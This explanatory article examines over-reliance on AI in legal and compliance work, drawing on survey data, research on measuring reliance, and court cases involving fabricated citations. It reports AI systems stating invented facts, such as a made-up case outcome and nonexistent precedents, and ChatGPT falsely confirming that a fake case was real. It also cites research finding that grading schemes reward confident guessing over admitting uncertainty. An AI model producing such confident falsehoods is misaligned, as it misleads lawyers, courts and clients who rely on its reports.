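# Over-reliance on AI in legal and compliance work, and how governance pressure affects human checking

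## Legal and compliance departments and their use of AI

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting AI output with less checking than the likelihood and seriousness of an error warrant. In legal and compliance work, the output is typically a summary of documents, a review of evidence or an assessment of risk, which the organisation then acts on by signing a contract, closing an investigation or filing a document with a court. In a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, 55 percent of respondents from listed companies named over-reliance as a concern, compared with 35 percent of those from private organisations. The survey figures measure concern, which may not match how often people over-rely on AI or how much they check its output.

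### What the departments do

Most large organisations employ their own lawyers, led by a general counsel. These in-house lawyers draft and negotiate contracts, handle disputes, advise managers on the law and instruct outside firms when a matter is too big or too specialised. Compliance staff see that the organisation follows the law and its own rules. They write policies, train employees, run the misconduct hotline, investigate reports and check the outside parties the organisation does business with. The two groups overlap. In Ethisphere's *The Cobbler’s Children* (2026), a survey of 134 organisations, 44 percent had a single global ethics and compliance team, 29 percent combined a central strategy with regional staff, and 20 percent kept the function mainly inside the legal department.

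Legal and compliance departments routinely check new suppliers. Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps wants to buy metal castings from a foreign foundry it has never dealt with. Before anyone signs, the compliance department has to find out who owns the foundry, whether an owner or director is on a sanctions list (a government's list of people and companies with whom it forbids business), and whether the foundry has a record of bribery or fraud. The lawyers then write the contract to suit the risk. Ownership is often the hardest of these to establish. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith et al., 2026) notes that people who evade sanctions hide behind shell companies and vary their names between jurisdictions.

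A compliance file on a foundry might run to 140 pages: an extract from the company register, three years of accounts, a questionnaire the foundry filled in itself, and a dozen local newspaper articles in translation. An analyst used to read the file and write a two-page summary. Now the analyst uploads the file and a language model writes the summary in about a minute. Suppose the summary is good except for one sentence. According to one of the newspaper articles, the customs authority opened an investigation into the foundry's export declarations in 2023. The model wrote that the investigation "closed without charges", which nothing in the file supports.

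### From the analyst to the board

The analyst has the file open and answers to a supervisor for the facts in the summary. With the right article, the analyst could find the error in five minutes.

The supervisor receives the two pages and a proposed risk rating, with the file attached, and may approve thirty such checks in a week. The supervisor answers to the general counsel for each approval and for how the team works, including how much time an analyst gets per file and whether the summary must cite a page for every claim. By the time the contract reaches the general counsel, the foundry's history is one paragraph in an approval memo. The general counsel answers to the chief executive and the board for the legal advice and, as a practising lawyer, usually to a professional body as well. The directors see a line in a quarterly report with the number of suppliers checked and the number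 rated high-risk. They answer to shareholders, and sometimes to a court, for whether the company had a working system of control, but seldom for an individual supplier.

These distinctions matter less outside the company. If the customs case is open and serious, an authority will normally pursue the company first, and then perhaps individuals who knew or should have known, though the details differ by country. The AI tool's vendor is rarely a useful target, because its contract usually limits what it will pay and a company generally cannot transfer its own legal duties to a software supplier. The most junior person is best placed to notice the sentence, and the people with the widest responsibility are the least likely to see it.

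It is also doubtful that much information about AI moves up this chain. *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn* (Sugue, 2026) reports on the latest round of Diligent Institute's *General Counsel Risk Index* (2026), a survey of about 200 senior legal executives. In that survey, 67 percent said that their legal departments review AI vendors and the related privacy, data and intellectual property issues, but only 23 percent said that legal regularly briefs the board or senior leadership on AI risks. IT, security or data teams more often handle that oversight, so some boards may get their briefings from elsewhere. Still, when Diligent Institute asked 147 legal leaders a broader question in March 2026, only 21 percent were very confident that their board receives the right mix of risk information.

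### How a language model writes the summary

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every possible next word (or fragment of a word), picking one, adding it and repeating. In pretraining, developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts a vast body of existing text well. They then train it on examples and ratings to follow instructions. To summarise the foundry's file, the tool combines the documents and the request into one passage, and the model continues it with words that are likely to follow. The summary is usually faithful to the documents, but the basic procedure doesn't check each finished sentence against the file. Some products add this check as a separate step, or link each sentence to a page.

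AI output that states something invented, such as a nonexistent court case, is usually called a hallucination, and the closed customs investigation is a small example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of the four from OpenAI, explain hallucination with ordinary statistics. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A program can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting valid statements from false ones, minus two correction terms. These corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (a person has one birthday and 364 other dates) and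 the model's probabilities are well calibrated. It follows that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could in principle teach the model to say when it doesn't know an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who select for high scores end up favoring models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

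This also explains why the model's writing is fluent. Grammar and professional tone are among the most regular features of text, so the model gets them right whether or not the content is true. A tired analyst's mistakes tend to come with clumsy sentences or gaps, and supervisors learn to look there. The sentence about the customs case reads like the sentences around it, so its style gives a supervisor no reason to check it.

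The frequency of such errors depends heavily on the task. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on one kind of arbitrary fact, the names of software packages. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package names in the output did not exist, and the best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024. Models that work from supplied material can do much better. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models drew findings from databases, one of them built from companies' annual reports. Most models had no findings that went beyond the data. For three models, 1.8 to 5.0 percent of the findings from the annual reports were true but could not be derived from the data, which is a milder fault than invention. Neither task is a supplier check, and newer models may have lower rates, but even low rates add up over a document. If a summary contains forty factual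 statements and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 55 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether better models will eliminate the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) surveys explanations for hallucination, including a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs. It also cites evidence that models have internal signals of their own uncertainty, which developers could use. Because the proof concerns all possible inputs, it does not set a minimum error rate for a specific task such as summarizing a file in two pages.

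### How older screening software differs

Compliance departments used software long before language models. A rule-based screening program compares the name of each customer or supplier with every name on the sanctions lists, gives each pair a similarity score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The program writes no prose, and the same input always produces the same alert. Anyone can look up the score and the rule that triggered it. Almost all the alerts are false alarms. In a bank, a level-1 analyst clears the obvious false alarms by comparing dates of birth and spellings, and passes the remaining alerts to a level-2 investigator.

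*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) compared fixed rules with language models for clearing sanctions alerts. Huyut created 12,200 synthetic bank customers, including real entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists under altered spellings, and ran a name-matching program over them. A set of fixed rules and three language models that a bank can run on its own premises then decided which alerts to clear, following the same written policy. The name-matching program found every exact name but only 69 percent of the people whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling. Later review cannot catch the people the program missed, because analysts see only customers who trigger an alert.

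At the clearing stage, the models saved a great deal of work. A rule that applied the policy's date-of-birth criterion sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to the investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 because they could also recognise different family names. But the models were less safe. In Huyut's planned analysis, the share of sanctioned people they let through was within two percentage points of the rule's. Huyut then discovered that 21 of the synthetic customers had wrongly constructed dates. Without those customers, the rule let no sanctioned people through and the models let through 1.6 to 2.2 percent, too many to pass the test. The causes differed by model. One treated trivial date discrepancies as real conflicts, another mistook a change of word order for a different name, and a third cleared alerts although its own written explanation pointed towards escalation.

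The rates come from synthetic people and three models, so they may not apply to a commercial tool that reads a supplier's file. The difference in kind between rules and language models probably still applies. A rule's owner can find its gaps by testing and describe them in a sentence. A language model handles messy input better, but its errors are harder to predict, and it gives plausible reasons for them.

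### Listed, private and regulated organisations

A listed company is one whose shares trade on a public stock exchange. Because anyone can buy the shares, the law requires the company to publish audited accounts and tell investors about risks that could materially affect it. US companies do this in a yearly filing, the Form 10-K. Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink the AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that about 72 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, named AI as a material risk in their latest 10-K. This figure measures declared concern. A private company's shares belong to a closed group, such as a family, its founders or an investment fund. Private companies usually make no such filing, so there is no equivalent figure for them, and they have no daily share price that reacts when something goes wrong.

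Whether an organisation is regulated depends on what it does, not on whether it is listed. All companies have to obey sanctions and bribery law, but a bank also needs a licence and has a supervisor who can inspect its files. A privately owned bank is therefore regulated but not listed, and the pump maker could be listed without being regulated in this sense. Either status can bring duties to check. Two such duties apply to regulated firms whether or not they are listed. Banks and other regulated firms must by law screen every customer against sanctions lists, as Smith and colleagues note. Huyut adds that from July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering law will require "meaningful human intervention" when a firm it covers uses an AI system to decide whether to take on or refuse a customer.

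This affects who might later ask to see the file on the foundry check. At a listed pump maker, it could be a securities regulator or a shareholder's lawyer, and at a private bank it could be the banking supervisor on a routine visit. At a private pump maker, the first request may come from a prosecutor. A comparison of listed and private organisations can easily confuse the effect of being listed with the effect of industry regulation, for example if the listed group contains more banks.

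### How many departments use AI

Legal departments have taken up AI quickly. In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), 86 percent of 300 US in-house legal professionals said their teams use generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) for legal work, up from 52 percent in 2025 and 23 percent in 2024. Of the teams that engage law firms, 54 percent already send them less work because of AI, which may mean one fewer reader for documents that an outside lawyer used to read as well. *‘We now ask the AI first’* (Wheway, 2026) reports that 82 percent of more than 250 senior in-house lawyers in the UK and Europe use AI. Close to 60 percent of those surveyed considered AI a reliable resource "completely" or "a lot", up from 40 percent a year earlier. Everlaw sells software for handling legal evidence, and Thomson Reuters, the partner in the European survey, sells legal research and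 AI tools.

Compliance teams started using AI later than legal departments. The *AI & Compliance Survey*, which the trade publication Compliance Week ran with the software company konaAI and published in April 2026, covers 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. More than 83 percent said that their organisations use AI, but about 30 percent said that their compliance teams did not yet use it for compliance tasks, and another 27 percent had done so for less than six months. Nearly 40 percent of the companies used AI for risk assessment and monitoring, the category closest to the foundry check. Most respondents said that AI projects were driven mainly from the top, 48 percent by executive leadership and 15 percent by the board. Only 42 percent trusted the output of their tools, and 48 percent were neutral.

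In June and July 2026, the Ethisphere survey asked respondents how far AI use had developed in their organisation as a whole and in its ethics and compliance function.

| How far AI use has come | Compliance function | Whole organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Small experiments only | 26.1% | 5.2% |
| Approved for certain tasks | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Widespread | 19.4% | 56.7% |
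| Advanced, with governance in place | 2.2% | 10.4% |

The bottom two rows add up to 67.2 percent of organisations (before rounding) and 21.6 percent of compliance functions. The gap may be closing. In a later article on the same survey, Ethisphere reported that 91 percent of the leaders had seen their team's AI use rise over the previous six months. When asked what held them back, 53 percent of the 117 who answered named accuracy or hallucination. That concern is a reason to use AI less, but it doesn't show that those who do use it check it well. Far fewer teams monitor their AI use than have a written policy on it.

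The two surveys' figures for compliance teams without AI, 30 percent and about 2 percent, do not necessarily conflict. Compliance Week's respondents answered around the turn of the year, and more than half came from companies with fewer than 5,000 employees. Ethisphere's answered about half a year later, and 89 percent came from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. The questions also differed.

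All four firms behind these two surveys have a commercial interest in the subject. Ethisphere runs a membership network for compliance professionals and charges companies to apply for its World's Most Ethical Companies award. Its partner Ethena (2026) sells AI agents for compliance work, a whistleblower hotline and a case management system. konaAI sells software that analyses transactions for signs of fraud and corruption. Verdian Insights, which acquires and develops compliance products, has owned Compliance Week since March 2025, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Compliance Week Sold to GRC Vendor Verdian Insights* (2025). Companies that sell compliance products benefit from a finding that compliance teams lag behind, and both reports urge those teams to catch up. The counts of who uses AI are probably less prone to bias than the advice based on them, though Ethisphere calls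 its results directional and not representative of all companies. Neither report separates listed from private organisations, so the adoption figures cannot show whether listed companies worry more about over-reliance simply because they use AI more.

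## What counts as over-reliance

Adoption figures tell us little about over-reliance. A department that runs every contract through AI may check the results more carefully than one that uses AI twice a year. Anyone measuring over-reliance first has to decide which behaviour to count. In experiments, researchers usually count how often a person accepts wrong advice. An organisation needs a different measure, because when the foundry summary arrives, nobody knows yet that the sentence about the customs investigation is wrong.

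The vocabulary comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. They used "disuse" for neglecting automation that could help, often because it had raised too many false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how well people can then do their part. Abuse can cause misuse. For example, if a general counsel buys an AI tool and doubles the number of files per analyst, the over-reliance that follows will show up in the analysts' conduct, though they didn't choose the workload.

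*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See trace such failures partly to poorly calibrated trust, meaning trust that does not match what the machine can do. Trust should also be specific, so that it varies with the function the machine is performing. An analyst with well-calibrated trust might accept a tool's list of directors after a glance and still look up every statement about the outcome of a legal case.

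### Two definitions

The outcome definition counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This suits experiments, because the experimenter knows the right answers, can plant errors in known places and then only has to count the cases of each. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 13 of which reported over-reliance in this way.

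Under the process definition given at the outset, a person over-relies on AI when they check its output less than the risk warrants, even if the output later proves right. Signing a supply contract based on an unread AI summary would normally count as over-reliance, but filing an unread summary of a routine staff meeting normally would not.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises two objections to the outcome definition. First, it judges reliance only once the result is known, so a patient who went to the best doctor in the world and had bad luck would count as having relied on the doctor inappropriately. Second, it can give opposite verdicts on identical conduct. Suppose an AI recommends approving two loan applications with identical details, a bank officer accepts both recommendations, and one borrower defaults. Under this definition, the officer over-relied on the AI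 for that loan but not for the other, although nothing available at the time distinguished them.

Fok and Weld prefer a definition they call strategy-graded reliance. A person relies appropriately if they accept the AI's advice when they should expect it to outperform them, and reject it otherwise. Luck then doesn't affect whether reliance counts as appropriate, but the definition allows only two choices, accepting or rejecting the advice. In legal work, the person can nearly always check the source as well. The process definition includes that option and accounts for how serious an error would be.

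Organisations have practical reasons to prefer the process definition. A company that already knew which summaries were wrong would correct them and need no reviewer, and many errors are never discovered. If the customs investigation into the foundry ends quietly next year, the pump maker may never learn that the summary was false when the supervisor approved it. But managers can decide how much checking a type of file should get, and they can observe to some extent whether it happens.

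Setting the standard is difficult because it requires estimating how often the tool errs and how much harm an error does, and reasonable people will disagree about both. Evidence of checking can also mislead, since a reviewer can keep a file open for ten minutes without reading it. To find out whether its checks work, an organisation has to compare a sample of approved summaries with the underlying files. Counting the errors that reviewers accepted is therefore useful to organisations too, because it helps show whether the standard is high enough.

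### Why agreement reveals little

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 supplier summaries, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A accepts 40 of the 50 wrong summaries and rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones. Measured by outcome, A's over-reliance rate is 80 percent and A's under-reliance rate is 10 percent. A rejects 105 summaries in total, and only 10 of them are wrong. A manager who saw only that A agrees with the tool on 89.5 percent of summaries might conclude that A reads critically, because A rejects about one in ten.

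Like Reviewer A, Reviewer B sends back 105 summaries, but B's include all the wrong ones. Another reviewer approves everything.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries accepted (of 50) | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Correct summaries rejected (of 950) | 95 | 55 | 0 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Agreement with the tool | 89.5% | 89.5% | 100% |

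A and B agree with the AI equally often, but B catches every error and A misses four out of five. Raees and Papangelis point out that how often people agree with the AI cannot show whether their reliance was appropriate. Eight of the experiments they reviewed reported this measure.

The over-reliance rate is harder to measure than the agreement rate because it depends on the few wrong summaries. If the company rechecks a random 100 of the 1,000, it should expect to find about five wrong ones. If it finds exactly five, there is a one-in-three chance that A accepted them all, and A would then look the same as someone who approves everything.

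Published rates also use different denominators. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in view. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold used in genetic testing. In about 7 percent of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Measured the same way, Reviewer A's 40 accepted errors come to 4 percent of the 1,000 summaries, rather than 80 percent of the 50 errors. The 7 percent may also slightly overstate the AI's influence, since some experts might have changed their answers on a second look anyway.

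Rosbach and colleagues could identify these reversals because they had each expert's unaided answer. Raees and Papangelis found the same two-step design, in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, in 20 of their 22 experiments. This design allows a stricter count, in which a person over-relies only if they give up a correct answer for wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance when the person's first answer already matches the AI's. A simpler count, based only on final decisions, treats any mistake the person shares with the AI as over-reliance. Legal departments rarely have a first answer to compare, because they bought the tool to avoid writing the summary themselves.

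The outcome rates can also conflict with how often a reviewer follows the tool overall. A perfect reviewer would accept 950 of the 1,000 summaries, and Reviewer A accepts only 895. By that measure A relies on the tool too little, yet A's over-reliance rate is 80 percent. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe the same contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too rarely, but most of the loss came from accepting its wrong recommendations.

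Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The reliance level is the probability that a person follows the AI when its advice differs from their own judgement. A person over-relies if this level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows how to weigh it, and under-relies if it is lower. The resulting losses are measured in points scored. Let R be the rational decision-maker's expected score, M the best expected score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does, and B the real person's expected score. R − M is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. M − B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the most that combining person and AI could add over always using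 the better of the two, to make results from different experiments comparable.

If we apply this approach loosely to the summaries, Reviewer B does as well as anyone could while sending back 105 of them, so the whole difference between A and B is discrimination loss. A needs a better way of finding the bad summaries. Telling A to be more sceptical would not help much if A then sent back another hundred more or less at random. Scoring by points also gives little weight to trivial misjudgements, because when the person and the AI are equally likely to be right, it hardly matters which one the person follows.

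None of these experiments gives a rate that we could apply to a legal department. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, typically online workers with no stake in the result, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. The pathologists are closer to lawyers in training and responsibility, but they judged images one at a time, with all the evidence on the screen.

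### Following bad advice and missing what the tool left out

An error of commission occurs when a person follows incorrect output, as the supervisor does by approving the foundry because the investigation "closed without charges." An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose another article in the foundry's file reports that one of its directors is on trial for bribery, and the summary leaves this out. The supervisor would make an error of omission by approving the foundry, even if every sentence in the summary were true. The older screening programs also lead to errors of omission when an analyst treats the lack of an alert as clearance for someone whose respelled name the program missed, as happened in Huyut's test.

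People made both kinds of error long before language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people overlooked problems an automated system had failed to flag and also acted on its incorrect advice. Divided attention partly explains these errors. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. A supervisor with thirty approvals a week and other work to do faces the same competition for attention.

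In legal work, omissions are usually harder to catch than false statements. An analyst can check a statement that has a page reference by reading one page, but may have to read all 140 to check that nothing important is missing. Fok and Weld describe a similar asymmetry in an experiment with mazes. If the AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can confirm the claim at a glance, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that there is no way out. Page references therefore protect a department much better against invented facts than against missing ones.

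Some errors of commission have the effect of an omission because they lead the reader to stop looking. "Closed without charges" is one example, whereas a false statement that the foundry had been convicted of fraud would probably prompt someone to check the file. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a similar asymmetry in language models. They gave models code to audit, along with notes from an analysis program, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to check them. Because the result concerns models and code, it is at most a hint about lawyers, but it is a direct warning to a department that plans to have one AI tool check another.

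Omissions also make errors harder to count. The 50 wrong summaries in the example include those with omissions only if whoever marked them wrong had read the files. A recheck that only verifies the sentences in each summary will find too few errors, which will make the reviewers look better than they are.

### Trust, heavy use and other things that resemble over-reliance

Survey respondents who name over-reliance as a concern may mean one of several other things, the simplest being heavy use. A team that uses AI on every file does not over-rely if it checks each summary in proportion to the risk. By the process definition, a lawyer who uses AI only once, for a court filing, over-relies if they check nothing.

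Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. Lee and See distinguish the two because reliance also depends on workload and confidence in one's own ability, among other things. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis add the opposite case, in which someone has to rely on a system they don't trust highly. The Compliance Week respondents who did not trust their tools' output therefore did not necessarily check it more than those who did.

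Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Bengio and colleagues define it as over-relying on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, which makes it almost the same as over-reliance. But over-reliance is a behaviour, and bias is only one possible cause of it. In one experiment they cite, 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of attitude fits the idea of bias, but people could also have been saving effort, which is sensible when little is at stake. A supervisor who knows the tool's limits but has only four minutes per file can over-rely on it without being biased. That supervisor needs a different remedy, because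 training against bias will not give them more time. Bengio and colleagues also note that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the design of the tool and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

Loss of skill is a decline in what people can do without the tool. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6 percent lower three months after AI support was introduced, though they describe this research as early and in need of confirmation. A department can lose skill even if its staff check every output properly, because checking a summary doesn't give them the same practice as writing one. This matters for later over-reliance because a reviewer who no longer knows what a customs file normally contains is less likely to notice what is missing.

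Unauthorised use means using a tool that the organisation has not approved. A lawyer who pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot may breach a duty to the client and still verify every line of the answer. A lawyer using an approved tool may leave the answer unchecked, and approval may encourage this if staff assume that someone else has already tested the output.

### Three hard cases

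Suppose the customs investigation really had closed without charges, and the supervisor approved the summary without opening the file. The outcome was fine, but the process was still over-reliance, because the contract was important and five minutes with the file would have settled the question. Such cases are common. If 5 percent of summaries are wrong, a supervisor who never opens a file will approve a correct summary 95 times out of 100, and each uneventful approval will make the habit seem safe. It may be harsh to discipline someone when no harm was done, but a lucky approval is as informative as an unlucky one for deciding how to handle the next hundred files.

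Now suppose the analyst reads all the articles about the foundry with care, but the translator wrote "closed" where the original had "suspended". The analyst over-relies by outcome, because they accept a false sentence, but not by process, because they did what the risk required. People can describe any check as careful after it fails, so this defence is credible only if the department set its standard beforehand. The defence also weakens once the department knows the check works poorly. If a sample shows that reviewers catch only 10 of 50 wrong summaries, repeating the same check on a serious risk is over-reliance, even if each reviewer is conscientious.

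The most difficult case is a tool that is more accurate than its reviewer. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, over-reliance is impossible when the best policy is to follow the AI every time, because a person cannot follow it too often.

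Review can even increase the number of errors. Suppose the tool gets 5 percent of summaries wrong and people who write them by hand get 10 percent wrong. Reviewer A sends back 105 summaries, colleagues rewrite them, and on average 10.5 of the new versions contain an error. With the 40 errors that A let through, the total is 50.5, slightly more than the 50 there would have been without review.

Checking can still be useful when the tool is better than the reviewer. A reviewer who could not write a more accurate summary may be able to check one sentence against the source. Fok and Weld list five experiments in which the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. If the same error-prone colleagues rewrite Reviewer B's 105 summaries, the company ends up with 10.5 errors instead of 50, because B has already found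 all the bad summaries.

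## Over-reliance in legal filings, investigations and compliance checks

Whether an AI error is discovered depends largely on who reads the output after the organisation has acted on it. Opponents in court have good reason to look for mistakes in a filing, but the summary of the foundry's file may not be read again until something goes wrong with the supplier. Departments use AI for both kinds of work, but most of what the public knows about over-reliance comes from the courts.

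| Task | Typical error | Who could catch it | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | A citation to a case that does not exist | The lawyer who signs, the opponent, the judge | Often within weeks, when the opponent looks it up |
| Document review in an investigation | A relevant email in the "irrelevant" pile | A reviewer who samples that pile | Only if another copy or a witness turns up |
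| Regulatory update | A wrong deadline or a missing duty | A specialist who reads the rule itself | At an inspection, perhaps years later |
| Third-party check | A lawsuit missing from the summary | The analyst who has the file | After a scandal or a prosecution |
| Sorting of whistleblower reports | A serious allegation in the low-priority queue | A case manager who reads the original | If the whistleblower tries again or goes outside |

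### Three documents that nobody checked

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) drew wide attention to AI-invented citations in court filings. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for earlier decisions that would support letting the claim proceed. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which invented several that fitted. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, and he read the brief for style but did not look up the cases.

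Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the decisions. The judge could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. The two lawyers then filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm a total of $5,000. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his accompanying reminder that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

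Anyone with a full legal database could have found in minutes that the cases were fake. Schwartz tried to check them, but he asked the same program that had made the error. By signing the brief, LoDuca indicated to the court that a second lawyer vouched for it, but no second lawyer had tested it. This is formal review, meaning human review that leaves a record but is unlikely to catch an error.

*Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025) was a similar case in London. A homeless man challenged his local council's failure to house him. A very junior barrister drafted the legal grounds, which cited five cases that did not exist and misstated a section of the Housing Act. The law centre that had hired the barrister filed the grounds. When the council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies, the law centre treated the problem as minor citation errors and sent no copies. A High Court judge ordered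 the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

In June 2025 two senior judges examined the case again. The barrister denied using AI, but the judges did not accept the explanation and concluded that the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then denied it. They referred the barrister and the responsible solicitor to their professional regulators. It remains unproven that AI wrote the citations, but the failure to check them is clear. The law centre had relied on the barrister for the law, as solicitors commonly do, and nobody there looked up the cases even after the council questioned them.

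At the same hearing, the judges considered a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools and the solicitor had relied on it, which reversed the usual order of checking.

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, read it and found a reference to a book by a fellow Sydney professor. Rudge knew the professor's work and knew the book did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and it repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the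 findings and recommendations still stood.

The report's writers, the partners at Deloitte who approved it and the officials who accepted it could all have looked up the references. The officials probably assumed that a firm charging that much had already checked them. No opponent was looking for mistakes. The errors came out because the department published the report and one of its readers happened to know the field, but most consulting reports stay inside the organisation that ordered them. KPMG, another large firm and a competitor of Deloitte, has had the same problem. In June 2026 Hale, in *A major KPMG report on AI*, described one of its publications as full of AI hallucinations.

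### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 1,545 cases on June 4, 2026 and 2,184 on October 10, according to Vaquill (2026), a seller of legal AI, for the October figure. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by November 23. About two-thirds of the cases listed in October came from the United States, partly because American court records are easier to get.

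The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By the time of Robert's article, Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth quarter, or about 2.2 a day, compared with 4.1 a day in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that the total is fairly low. Charlotin sells a program that checks references, so this opinion runs against a commercial interest. Some of the fall may be due to delay. Judges rule weeks or months after a filing, and Charlotin keeps finding older decisions, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise.

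Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, as Hicks notes, so they are limited evidence about legal departments. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the culprits had mostly used chatbots rather than products built for legal research. Judges have lost patience with the lawyers among them. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, writing that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". That lawyer still won part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits, which means that a fake citation can appear in a case without changing its result.

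In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

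Experienced staff in large organisations make the mistake too. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". According to the Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A legal department that approves and logs every AI tool it buys can still receive AI output through what its staff think of as a search engine.

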